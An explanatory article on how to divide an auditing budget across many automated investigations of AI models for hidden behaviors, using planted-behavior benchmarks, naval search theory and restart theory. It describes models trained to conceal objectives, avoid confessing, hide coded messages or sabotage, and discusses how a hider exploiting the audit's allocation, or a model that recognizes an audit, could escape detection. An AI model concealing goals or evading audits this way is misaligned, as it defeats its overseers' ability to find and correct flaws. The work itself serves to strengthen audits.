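# Allocating a fixed auditing budget across many independent searches for hidden behaviors

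## What is an auditing budget, and what is it spent on?

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model has goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend. Developers run these audits before releasing a model, and *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes them as increasingly reliant on other AI models. A human team investigates a model once, but an automated investigation can be repeated a thousand times from the same starting point if the budget allows. Whoever plans the audit must therefore decide how many investigations to run, how long each should last and how they should differ from one another. Few published studies address these decisions directly, though several report relevant numbers.

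The target model is the model under investigation. A hidden behavior is a tendency of the target model that it does not disclose when asked and that the auditor does not know in advance, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of giving one company's researchers only praise. An investigator agent is an AI agent that questions and examines the target model, usually over many steps and with tools, and then reports what it suspects. A run is one complete investigation, started without knowledge of any other. A run's depth is the effort spent on it. Auditors can measure depth in conversation turns, hours, dollars or tokens, which are the word fragments that language models read and write and that vendors charge for. The budget is the total effort available for all the runs and for checking their reports.

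### Why auditors practice on planted behaviors

Researchers can't measure how often audits succeed on ordinary models, because they don't know what flaws those models have. If the auditors find nothing, the model may have no flaws, or they may have missed one. Researchers therefore train a known flaw into a model, keep it secret from the auditors, and see who finds it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game with four human teams. The organizers first taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that reward models (the models that score a chatbot's answers during training) make 52 errors, all of them fictional, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal why, and it went on to exploit the other five too. Three teams had the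 model's weights and training data, and all three traced the odd behavior to its cause. Their key discovery took 1.5, 31 and 10 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed after more than 70 hours. Access seems to have mattered more than effort, but the teams also differed in size and background. Anthropic's shorter account of the game, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

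A human team cannot replay the game once it has learned the answer, so each team yields one result, but an agent can be run on the same target many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that an investigator agent solved the game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when an outer loop pooled the findings of many agents. The 13% is a per-run detection probability, written p, which is the chance that one run of a stated kind finds a given hidden behavior. It may not carry over to other targets, partly because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

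### AuditBench

One target gives one value of p. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 targets. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model with publicly available weights, trained to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 that has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, show in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. For example, one version hides coded messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests that the output will be used as synthetic data.

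The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed PRISM-4 exhibiting the behavior. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that had revealed the behavior in PRISM-4, so the model learned from descriptions rather than examples. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a March 2026 blog post that the models trained on documents admitted their behavior on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for the models trained on conversations.

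A second stage of training taught the targets not to confess. The researchers collected conversations in which a model playing PRISM-4 had confessed, and had another model rewrite the replies so that they revealed nothing. In one variant, they trained the target to imitate the rewritten replies (supervised fine-tuning). In the other, they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to also penalize the original confessions, which produced the more secretive models. Fourteen behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession make 56 targets.

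The investigator agent in these experiments runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its instructions are to find a behavior that somebody has planted. After writing 25,000 tokens, excluding tool output, it must narrow its candidates to at most ten. A second model, which has the true description, then judges whether any of them captures the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues made 16 such runs for every target under each of 13 tool settings, or 896 runs per setting. When the agent could only write system prompts and chat with the target, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

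The March blog post gives about 37% for the same setting, but that figure predates a correction to the training data. The researchers noticed that many of the KTO versions of their models did not stop at the end of an answer and went on to write an imaginary reply from the user. This happened because, on average, 11% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They fixed the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments, which gave 35.5%.

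This figure may not carry over to a real audit. The test was generous in some respects, because the agent knew there was something to find, it had ten guesses, and the judge knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a narrow behavior into a finished model may also leave clearer traces than a flaw that grows diffusely out of ordinary training. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and auditors are improving. After Rosu and Wang trained the same model on auditing tasks by reinforcement learning, it matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their held-out tests of audit quality. A value of p therefore applies to a particular combination of auditor, target, tools and depth, and has to be measured again if any of them changes.

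### The choice an auditor faces

Write B for the budget and d for the depth of each run. Two further costs come with every run. The first is a start-up cost, s. A fresh run has no memory of earlier ones, so the agent must again read the instructions for its tools, and learn again how the target answers when nothing unusual is going on. The second, v, is the cost of checking what the run reports. If all runs are alike, each costs c = s + d + v, and the auditor can afford

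n = B / (s + d + v)

runs, rounded down.

Suppose an auditor has a budget of a million tokens, and each run uses 5,000 tokens for start-up, has a depth of 25,000 and uses 20,000 for checking. Each run then uses 50,000 tokens, so the auditor can do 20 runs. Halving the depth to 12,500 raises the number of runs to only 26, because each run still uses 25,000 tokens for start-up and checking. The 25,000-token limit in AuditBench likewise covers only part of what a run uses, since it leaves out the tool outputs that the agent must read and the computation that the target uses to answer.

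Developers already make this choice on a large scale. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested a version of Anthropic's own audit with the settings the company would use before a release. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, which are short descriptions of a situation to try. That works out to about three attempts per situation. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a web summary of Anthropic's method, the company runs 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, or about two attempts each. The same number of sessions could have covered more situations once each, or fewer situations ten times each. These sessions are also narrower than a run in AuditBench, because each starts from a prescribed situation, while the AuditBench agent must decide where to look.

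Checking can take a large share of the money or of human attention, which is scarcer. A run in AuditBench ends with up to ten suspicions, so 20 runs may produce 200, most of them false. In the test by Treutlein and colleagues, one researcher had two hours to judge five models. That is too little time to read thousands of transcripts, so the reviewer has to sample the most alarming ones. Machine reading is faster but still costs money. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on model use when it investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. METR was reconstructing known events rather than looking for an unknown tendency, so its spending doesn't tell us what an audit would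 cost, but it does show how expensive reading can be when there is a lot of material.

### The chance that at least one run succeeds

Suppose one run finds the behavior with probability p. It misses with probability 1 - p. If a second run is independent of the first and has the same chance, both miss with probability (1 - p) × (1 - p), and n such runs all miss with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds the behavior is whatever remains:

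P(at least one success) = 1 - (1 - p)^n

Anthropic measured a 13% success rate for its investigator agent, so one run misses with probability 0.87. Four runs all miss with probability 0.87^4 = 0.57, which leaves a 43% chance of at least one success. With ten runs, that chance is 75%. The detection curve plots this chance against the number of runs or the total budget. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, because a further run helps only if all the earlier ones have failed. The second run adds about 11 percentage points and the tenth adds fewer than 4. The auditor needs 22 runs to reach 95%.

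In theory, an agent that fails seven times out of eight becomes a fairly reliable detector when given 22 attempts. How reliable it is in practice depends on several assumptions.

The formula works only if p is the same for every run, so p must describe one kind of run against one target with one behavior, not an average over many targets. If half the AuditBench targets had p = 0.71 and the other half had p = 0, the average would still be 35.5%, and using that average in the formula would give a 99% chance of success after ten runs. But ten runs would expose nearly every target in the first half and none in the second, for an overall rate of 50%.

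It also requires conditional independence, meaning that once the target and the behavior are fixed, the failure of one run doesn't change the probability that the next will fail. Starting each run afresh helps, since no agent can pick up another's mistaken hunch. But the runs may still share a common cause of failure, such as the same prompt or auditor model. If the prompt steers every agent away from the one topic that triggers the behavior, all of them will miss it.

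In AuditBench, a run succeeds when a judge who knows the answer finds it among the ten guesses, but a real auditor has no such judge and must pick the true report out of the false ones. Three of the five models in Treutlein and colleagues' study had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Individual transcripts contained plain evidence against all three, yet the automated auditor's overall report and average scores revealed only one. The human reviewer found the other two by reading transcripts. The formula gives the chance that the evidence turns up somewhere, which is an upper limit on the chance that anyone acts on it.

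The calculation also assumes that a hidden behavior exists and that p is known. These assumptions hold when researchers have planted the behavior themselves and can count successes. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden behavior, and has to use a value of p measured on other targets, which may be easier or harder.

Finally, p is assumed to stay constant as n grows. That is reasonable if extra runs come with extra money. With a fixed budget, each additional run leaves less effort for the others, and shallower runs usually find less. If an auditor goes from four runs to ten and p drops from 13% to 5% as a result, the chance of success falls from 43% to 40%.

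## How does classical search theory divide a fixed effort?

So far all runs have been interchangeable. In practice an auditor can aim a run at a particular suspected behavior, such as political bias or sabotage, and must decide how many runs to give each one. The US Navy faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when it had too few planes and ships to look everywhere for enemy submarines. Its analysts worked out how to divide a fixed effort among places, some more promising than others, and the same mathematics applies to other searches.

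### From submarines to a theory

The physicist Philip Morse directed the Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which issued its first report on submarine search in May 1942. Morse recalls in *Search Theory* (1974) that even this rudimentary theory produced better plans than the Navy's earlier, more intuitive tactics. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, worked out how best to distribute search effort. He wrote up the group's results in a confidential 1946 report, *Search and Screening*, and published the main ideas later. *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) divides limited effort between two related tasks, and *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) extends the method to a continuous region.

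Lawrence Stone gave the theory its standard form in his 1975 book *Theory of Optimal Search*. He had learned the subject at sea in 1968, when he spent seven weeks on a research ship near the Azores advising on where to look for the lost nuclear submarine *Scorpion*. A colleague, Henry Richardson, had turned experts' scenarios for the loss into a probability map. According to *Search Theory* (2017), a profile of Stone by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, the crew eventually found the wreck within 200 yards of the map's most probable cell.

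Search theorists call the thing they are looking for the "target". In an audit, that would be the hidden behavior, but "target" could be confused with the target model, so "object" is clearer here.

### What uncoordinated searching costs

Suppose an object is equally likely to be anywhere in a region of area A. A plane flies a path of length L, and its equipment detects whatever lies within a strip of width W along the path. The plane sweeps an area WL, and the ratio z = WL/A is its coverage. In an exhaustive search, the crew flies parallel strips that never overlap, so it finds the object with probability z, and with certainty once z reaches 1.

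Koopman analyzed a path that wanders at random. Cut the path into N short pieces, each in an independent place. One piece sweeps a fraction z/N of the region, so it misses the object with probability 1 - z/N, and all the pieces miss with probability (1 - z/N)^N. As N grows, this approaches e^(-z), where e is about 2.718. The chance of success is therefore

b(z) = 1 - e^(-z)

This random-search law is an example of a detection function, which gives the probability that a given amount of effort spent searching a place will find the object if it is there.

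At z = 1, the plane has swept an area as large as the whole region, but it finds the object only 63% of the time, compared with 100% for an exhaustive search, because it covers some places more than once and others not at all. A random search needs a coverage of z = 3 to reach 95%, which is three times the effort of the exhaustive search.

The law also describes people looking for a book on disordered shelves. Morse reports that they scan 100 to 200 books a minute, and that false alarms slow them down without changing the shape of the curve. At 150 books a minute, a person searching 1,500 books has a 63% chance of finding the one they want within ten minutes.

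Repeated independent runs of an audit follow the same exponential curve. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n runs fail is (1 - p)^n, which equals e^(-z) when the coverage z is -n × ln(1 - p). At p = 13%, each run adds about 0.14 to the coverage.

Coordinating the runs can therefore help a lot. Suppose an auditor has 20 topics, exactly one of which would expose the behavior, and enough money for 20 runs. If one run on the right topic always suffices, giving every run its own topic guarantees success. If each run instead picks its topic uniformly at random, the chance of success is 1 - 0.95^20, or 64%. Investigator agents do not pick uniformly, however, and may share favorite topics. If each has only a 1% chance of choosing the crucial topic, 20 runs succeed just 18% of the time. Morse similarly warns planners that covering an area evenly takes planning and control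 even when the individual tracks are random.

Naval planners nevertheless used the random-search law for most purposes, because real search paths are messy. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, considers a plane with a search width of 40 miles and a typical navigation error of 20 miles. At that level of error, tracks meant to be parallel do about as well as random ones. An agent that drifts from its assigned topic likewise leaves a gap and duplicates another agent's work.

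### Dividing the effort among unequal areas

Now let the object be likelier in some places than in others. Take three areas of equal size, and let the searcher believe that the object is in area 1 with probability q₁ = 0.5, in area 2 with q₂ = 0.3 and in area 3 with q₃ = 0.2. These are prior probabilities, meaning beliefs held before the search begins. One unit of effort gives one area a coverage of 1, the search within each area is random, and the budget B is 2 units. The searcher has to choose efforts z₁, z₂ and z₃, none of them negative, that add up to B and maximize the chance of detection:

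P = q₁(1 - e^(-z₁)) + q₂(1 - e^(-z₂)) + q₃(1 - e^(-z₃))

The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which acts as a price per unit of effort. The searcher maximizes P - λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) and then adjusts the price until the total effort equals the budget. Setting the derivative with respect to each zᵢ to zero gives

qᵢ e^(-zᵢ) = λ

The left side is what a little more effort in area i would add to the chance of detection. If it were higher in one area than in another, moving some effort there would raise P, so at the best division it must be the same in every area that gets any effort. Solving for the effort gives

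zᵢ = ln(qᵢ/λ) if qᵢ is greater than λ, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise.

With a budget of 2, λ is about 0.160 and the efforts are 1.14, 0.63 and 0.23. This plan finds the object 52% of the time, compared with 49% for equal shares and 43% for putting all the effort into area 1.

*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) gives a short proof that this plan is optimal. For the chosen λ, the plan maximizes qᵢ b(zᵢ) - λzᵢ in each area, so it also maximizes the total, which is the detection probability minus λ times the total effort. Therefore, no plan that uses the same effort or less can have a higher detection probability.

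A small budget should be concentrated on few areas. If the searcher has only half a unit of effort, all of it should go to area 1. Area 2 should receive effort only once q₁e^(-z₁) has fallen to 0.3, which happens after ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 units. Area 3 should receive none until the searcher has used 1.32 units in total.

When the areas differ in size, the searcher should compare them by probability per unit of area. In one of Morse's examples, a small area covering a fifth of the region has a 0.4 probability of containing the object, and the rest has a 0.6 probability. If the total effort is less than about a quarter of what one complete sweep would take, the searcher should put all of it into the small area, even though the object is probably elsewhere. Similarly, an auditor should start with a suspicion that takes little effort to check, even if a broader, vaguer one is more likely to be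 true.

Braga compares six ways of splitting the same effort over four equal cells with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Putting all the effort in the likeliest cell gives a 35% chance of detection, and equal shares give 39%. The other four, such as splitting the effort evenly between the top two cells or in proportion to the probabilities, give between 43.5% and 45%. By the formula above, the optimum is about 45.6%. A plan that favors the likelier cells without abandoning the next ones therefore gets most of the benefit, which is reassuring for an auditor whose priors are rough guesses.

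### Plans for a budget that may change

An audit may end up with less time than planned, or more. In the three-area example, the searcher can allow for this by applying effort in a particular order. The first 0.51 units go to area 1, the next 0.81 are split evenly between areas 1 and 2, and everything after that is split evenly among all three. Whenever the search stops, the effort used so far has been divided in the best way for that total. Stone calls such a plan uniformly optimal, and Richardson notes that it also minimizes the expected time to detection.

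The order makes sense given how the searcher's beliefs change after each failure. If effort zᵢ in area i finds nothing, the searcher multiplies that area's probability by e^(-zᵢ), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Under the plan, the searcher works on the most probable area until it is only as probable as the second, then on both until they are only as probable as the third. After 2 units of effort without success, the object is equally likely to be in any of the three.

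Koopman showed that a searcher gains nothing by drawing up a new plan after a failure, as Engler (1970) points out in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*. If a search fails and the searcher then divides some additional effort optimally, the total effort spent in each place is the same as if all of it had been available from the start. This is because the original plan already allows for failure, which is the only information this kind of search can provide before it succeeds. The result no longer holds if runs also provide clues or show that the assumed detection rates were wrong.

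Uniformly optimal plans do not always exist. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, restates Stone's sufficient conditions for them. For separate areas, the conditions are that the detection function starts at zero and is continuous, increasing and concave, so extra effort brings diminishing returns.

Otherwise, the best order of search can depend on the budget. Suppose area 1 holds the object with probability 0.6 and requires 2 units of effort, with no chance of success on less, while area 2 holds it with probability 0.4 and requires 1 unit. The best choice is area 2 with a budget of 1 unit and area 1 with a budget of 2. But a searcher who has spent the first unit in area 2 can't finish area 1 with the second, so no single order is best for both budgets. An auditor in this position has to know the budget in advance to choose the best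 order.

Under the random-search law, returns diminish from the first unit of effort, but under other kinds of search they may not. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) therefore solved the division for detection functions of any form. The equal-return condition becomes qᵢ bᵢ′(zᵢ) = λ, where bᵢ′ is the slope of the detection function in area i. When returns first rise and then fall, a poor division can also satisfy this condition, so the searcher has to compare the divisions that do. An investigator agent that learns little until it understands its tools may well have such a detection function, so the length of a run needs a separate analysis.

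### Choosing one run at a time

Effort at sea comes in hours that a planner can split as finely as necessary, but runs come whole. Suppose one run aimed at place i costs cᵢ and finds the object with probability aᵢ if it is there. David Blackwell showed how to minimize the expected cost of finding it: always look next where

qᵢ × aᵢ / cᵢ

is highest, and update the probabilities after each miss. A miss in place i changes its probability from qᵢ to qᵢ(1 - aᵢ)/(1 - qᵢaᵢ), and the probability of every other place j rises from qⱼ to qⱼ/(1 - qᵢaᵢ).

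An auditor might suspect one of three behaviors. The tools work better on some of them than on others, and each run on the third uses twice as much of the budget as a run on either of the first two.

| Suspicion | Prior probability | Chance that one run finds it, if real | Cost of a run (tokens) | Chance of success per 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50,000 | 0.10 |
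| Political bias | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50,000 | 0.12 |
| Sabotage | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 0.05 |

The first run should look for political bias, although flattery is the likelier problem, because the tools are twice as good at detecting bias. If the run fails, the probability of bias drops from 0.30 to 0.20, and that of flattery rises from 0.50 to 0.57. The next two runs go to flattery, the fourth to bias, the fifth and sixth to flattery again, and the seventh to sabotage. Together the seven runs use 400,000 tokens and have a 59% chance of success.

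When all runs cost the same and each additional run in a place adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, the rule also gives the highest chance of detection after any number of runs. When costs differ, the rule can leave too little of a fixed budget for the next run it prescribes, and the auditor may do better by planning the last few runs together.

The advice can reverse in what search theorists call a whereabouts search, where the searcher also wins by correctly guessing the location once the effort has run out. Richardson reports Joseph Kadane's result that in many such cases it is best to search every area except the likeliest, and to guess the likeliest if nothing turns up. In the three-area example with 2 units of effort, this gives the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 68% for dividing the effort to maximize detection and guessing only after a failure. The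 strategy could help a benchmark agent that knows there is a behavior to find and gets credit for naming it, but it is of little use to an auditor who must produce evidence.

### From areas of sea to types of behavior

In an audit, types of behavior replace areas, tokens replace flying hours, and the investigator agent's tools replace radar. Suppose the three areas are three types of behavior, and a run aimed at the right type succeeds 13% of the time. (Anthropic measured that rate for runs that were free to look anywhere, so it is only illustrative here.) An auditor with 14 runs should then assign 8, 4 and 2 of them to the three types, which gives a 51% chance of success.

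The auditor has to know how well the tools work in practice, and the Navy learned not to rely on the manufacturer's figures. Morse writes that the search width of radar planes hunting German submarines in wartime was between a half and a third of what the manufacturer claimed. The claim came from laboratory tests with perfectly tuned sets and expert operators, while the planes carried worn sets and tired operators. Under the random-search law, a planner who expected a coverage of 2, and so an 86% chance of success, would have had a chance of between 49% and 63%.

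Morse's remedy was to scatter dummy targets along a marked course and send observers down it without telling them where the targets were. A reliable estimate needed at least about 20 sightings, and he preferred 100 or more, pooled across observers who did not know one another's results. Benchmarks such as AuditBench are trials of this kind, with planted behaviors as the dummy targets, though planted behaviors may be easier to spot than real ones.

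The analogy is weaker for the map, because an ocean chart covers the whole ocean but no auditor has a complete list of the ways a model can go wrong. If there is a 20% chance that the behavior belongs to no type on the list, the 52% in the three-area example falls to 42%, and redistributing effort among the listed types cannot make up for the loss. Hong proves that a uniformly optimal plan eventually finds the object as effort grows without limit, if detection at each location becomes certain with enough effort and the searcher has not ruled out the true location. A type missing from the list has in effect been ruled out. The auditor can add an "anything else" category and assign some open-ended runs to it, although both its prior and its detection rate would be guesses.

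Types of behavior also overlap, unlike areas of sea. An agent looking for flattery may come across sabotage. Summing over types as if they were separate areas therefore understates what a run can find, and the best division may favor broad runs over runs that examine one type in depth.

The 52% also depends on the priors, since it is an average over the searcher's own beliefs about where the object is. If the object is really in area 1, the plan finds it 68% of the time; in area 2, 47%; in area 3, only 20%. Hong distinguishes the subjective probability of detection from the true one, and shows by example that the plan with the highest subjective probability can have a lower true probability than another plan at every moment of the search. There is no general fix, because the plan with the highest true probability puts all its effort where the object is, and choosing that plan requires already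 knowing the location.

According to INFORMS, Koopman disliked subjective probabilities, and Stone replied that the theory is hard to apply without them. Too few submarines have been lost in the same way to estimate probabilities from past cases. The *Scorpion* map worked although it rested on experts' scenarios, but one success is little evidence of how well the method performs on average. Auditors are somewhat better placed than Stone was, because they can examine many models and count which flaws turn up. When experts disagree, planners usually average their probabilities and then plan. Hong gives examples in which making a plan for each expert and averaging the plans would have had a higher true chance of detection, although this approach never scores better on the averaged probabilities.

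### When the object can hide

Nakai (1988) distinguishes one-sided search, in which the object rests or moves by a given rule, from two-sided search, in which it evades by choice. Two-sided search generally calls for game theory. Searching for a wreck is one-sided because the wreck stays where it fell. An audit can be two-sided, because a saboteur who plants a behavior in a model and knows how the audit will divide its effort can choose the type of behavior that the auditor will neglect. Developers can unintentionally create the same situation if they train away whatever their audit finds and never change the audit, since the flaws that survive are the ones it misses.

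The three areas with a budget of 2 make a simple search game in which the searcher divides the effort and the hider picks an area to minimize the chance of detection. If the searcher uses the division 1.14, 0.63 and 0.23, the hider picks area 3 and is found only 20% of the time. If the searcher divides the effort equally, the chance is 49% wherever the hider goes. If the hider chooses each area with probability one third, every possible division succeeds at most 49% of the time. Neither side can therefore do better by changing its strategy, so equal division and equally likely hiding places are the minimax solution.

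In this example, dividing the effort equally rather than by the priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 lowers the chance of detection by only 3 percentage points if the priors are right, and raises it by 29 points if somebody has exploited them.

The best division also depends on how well the tools work in each area. Suppose a unit of effort produces a coverage of 2 in area 1, 1 in area 2 and 0.5 in area 3. If an object is equally likely to be in each area, the best division of 2 units is 0.78, 0.87 and 0.35, so the area with the worst tools gets the least. Against a hider, the searcher must make the chance of detection equal everywhere, which takes efforts of 0.29, 0.57 and 1.14 and guarantees a 44% chance of detection. More than half the budget goes to area 3, where effort is least effective, because a clever hider would otherwise choose that area.

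An auditor who believes there is a saboteur should therefore devote much of the effort to the behaviors that the tools detect worst, and one who doesn't should often do the reverse. The game covers only the choice among listed types, so it leaves out a target model that recognizes the audit and behaves well throughout, which would lower the detection rate for every type.

An auditor with only one run cannot divide it, and any fixed choice of behavior to search for fails against a hider who knows that choice. The auditor therefore has to choose at random. If one run would find the three behaviors with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the minimax solution is to search for them with probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, in inverse proportion to the detection rates. The chance of detection is then 0.4/7, or about 6%, whichever behavior the hider picks. This holds even if the hider knows the probabilities,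 as long as the hider doesn't learn which behavior the auditor drew.

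## When do many shallow runs beat fewer deep ones?

An auditor who has decided which behavior to look for must still decide how long each run should last. Suppose the target model has one hidden behavior and the auditor knows the success curve p(d), the probability that a run of depth d finds it. Deeper runs are more likely to succeed, but a fixed budget covers fewer of them.

The table shows an invented case with a budget of 400,000 tokens. For now, start-up and checking cost nothing.

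| Depth of each run (tokens) | Chance that one run succeeds | Number of runs | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 40 | 55% |
| 25,000 | 13% | 16 | 89% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 4 | 76% |

The medium runs produce the most successes for a given budget. A shallow run uses 40% as much of the budget as a medium one but succeeds less than a sixth as often. A deep run uses four times as much as a medium one but succeeds only 2.3 times as often.

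### The best run to repeat

If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget B pays for B/c such runs. They all fail with probability

(1 - p)^(B/c) = e^(-rB), where r = -ln(1 - p)/c

The auditor should therefore repeat the kind of run with the highest r. Dong and Shigida (2026) call this quantity the negative log failure likelihood per dollar in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*. In search theory, it is the coverage per unit of cost. It is 0.20 per 100,000 tokens for the shallow runs in the table, 0.56 for the medium ones and 0.36 for the deep ones.

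A mixture of different runs might seem safer, but Dong and Shigida prove that it can't do better if the auditor can buy fractions of a run. Let a run of kind i cost cᵢ, and let aᵢ = -ln(1 - pᵢ). If the auditor makes kᵢ runs of each kind, they all fail with probability e^(-A), where A = k₁a₁ + k₂a₂ + … The auditor wants A to be as large as possible without spending more than B. Let r* be the highest available value of aᵢ/cᵢ. Then aᵢ is at most r*cᵢ for every kind of run, so

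A ≤ r*(k₁c₁ + k₂c₂ + …) ≤ r*B

Spending the whole budget on the kind with ratio r* gives A = r*B exactly, which no mixture can exceed.

Runs can't be divided, so the auditor faces an unbounded knapsack problem, which means filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items when any item can be repeated. Repeating the best kind of run leaves too little budget for one more, so the loss is always smaller than what another run would contribute. This loss is negligible when the budget covers 16 runs but can matter when it covers three.

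The proof also assumes that runs fail independently, and that p is known and is the same for every run of the same kind. Dong and Shigida acknowledge that an auditor who faces behaviors of varying difficulty may do better by mixing kinds of run. Even with a single planted behavior, p is hard to measure. AuditBench uses 16 runs for each target and tool setting. If two of 16 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for p is about 2% to 38%, which is wider than the range of success rates in the table.

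### Hazard: what the next token is worth

The best run length depends on how the chance of success changes during a run. The hazard, h(d), is the chance of success per unit of further effort for a run that has reached depth d without succeeding. Adding up the hazard from the start of the run to depth d gives the cumulative hazard, H(d), which equals -ln(1 - p(d)). If the total effort a run takes is just its depth, then r = H(d)/d, the average hazard over the run, and the best depth to repeat is the one with the highest average.

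In the example, the hazard per 10,000 tokens averages 0.020 over the first 10,000 tokens, 0.079 over the next 15,000 and 0.029 over the last 75,000. If a run has found nothing after 25,000 tokens, continuing it to 100,000 gives a 20% chance of success. Using the same 75,000 tokens for three fresh runs of 25,000 each gives a 34% chance that at least one succeeds.

*Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020) analyzes restarting a random process at a fixed interval until it succeeds. Each restart repeats the first stretch of the hazard curve. If the hazard falls throughout a run, restarting replaces later stretches with the higher hazard of the first, which raises the chance of success by any time after the first restart, whatever the interval. If the hazard rises throughout, restarting lowers that chance because it abandons each run as success becomes more likely.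 If the hazard is constant, restarting makes no difference, because a run that has searched for an hour without success is as promising as a new one.

A hazard that first rises and then falls produces an S-shaped success curve, which starts slowly, steepens and levels off. The best run length is then finite. A run should continue past the hazard's peak, because the hazard is still above its average over the run so far, and each further token raises that average. The run should stop once the hazard has fallen to that average.

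### Start-up, checking and rereading

With the start-up cost s and the checking cost v included, the ratio becomes

r = H(d)/(s + d + v)

The fixed overhead of start-up and checking favors longer runs. With a constant hazard, run length would not matter without this overhead, but with it, one run that uses the whole budget is best because it incurs the overhead only once. If the hazard falls as a run goes on, the best run would be vanishingly short without overhead, and the overhead makes a longer run best. For example, if H(d) grows as the square root of d, the best depth is s + v, so the auditor should spend half the budget on searching and half on start-up and checking.

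In the example with 400,000 tokens, suppose start-up and checking add 25,000 tokens to every run. The budget then covers 11 shallow runs, with a 20% chance of success, eight medium ones (67%) or three deep ones (66%). The deep run has a slightly higher r than the medium one, 0.285 against 0.279 per 100,000 tokens, but three deep runs leave 25,000 tokens unspent. Two deep runs and three medium ones use the whole budget and have the best chance, 68%. With a million tokens, rounding to whole runs matters less, and eight deep runs beat twenty medium ones by 94.2% to 93.8%. These margins are tiny, but the fixed costs have erased the medium runs' lead of 13 percentage points over the deep ones.

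Rereading favors shorter runs. An agent usually processes the whole transcript so far at each turn, so the cost of a run can grow faster than its number of turns. Dong and Shigida found that the cost of their programming agent grew almost with the square of the number of calls to the model. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, the agent reads about 500n² tokens over n turns. If each run also uses a fixed 45,000 tokens and the hazard per turn is constant, r is highest at √(45,000/500), or between nine and ten turns. Vendors may charge less for text that the model has already processed. At a tenth of the price, the best run would have 30 turns. The best length depends on whether the budget is in dollars, in tokens written or in hours, even when the agent's behavior is the same.

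### What computer scientists learned about restarts

The same question arises for Las Vegas algorithms, which are programs that make random choices and always give a correct answer when they stop, but whose running time varies. For example, a program might look for values that make a logical formula true by starting with a random guess and revising it. An unlucky start can keep it running for hours when a fresh start would have taken seconds.

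Such programs often have heavy-tailed running times. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) explains that the probability of still running after time t then falls more slowly than any exponential. If that probability is 1/(1 + t), half the runs finish within one unit of time, but 10% are still going after nine units and 1% after 99. The average running time is infinite. Restarting unfinished runs after every unit cuts the share still unfinished after nine units from 10% to 0.2%.

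Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman established the central results in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). They proved that a programmer who knows the distribution of running times can minimize the expected time by stopping every run at the same cutoff, although for some distributions the best cutoff is infinite, meaning that the programmer should never restart. For a programmer who does not know the distribution, they devised a universal sequence of run lengths:

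1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

In the universal sequence, whenever the program has completed two runs of some length, it makes one of twice that length. The expected time is longer than with the best fixed cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, says that programmers now use this sequence more often than a fixed cutoff, because finding a good cutoff requires extensive knowledge of the runtime distribution and a bad one can be much worse than never restarting.

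The sequence works because it divides the effort evenly among short, medium and long runs. Its first 15 runs consist of eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets eight units of effort. An auditor with 400,000 tokens could make these 15 runs with a unit of 12,500 tokens. If the hazard in the example is constant between the three known depths, and start-up and checking again use no tokens, the runs have an 81% chance of finding the behavior. The auditor loses 8 percentage points compared with the best single length, but doesn't need to know anything about the success curve. Choosing 10,000 tokens by mistake would have lost 34 points.

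With a fixed budget, the order of the runs makes no difference, so the auditor can start them all at once. Each of the four lengths gets a quarter of the budget, which guarantees at least a quarter of the coverage the best length would have achieved with the whole budget. In the example, the split achieves about three quarters.

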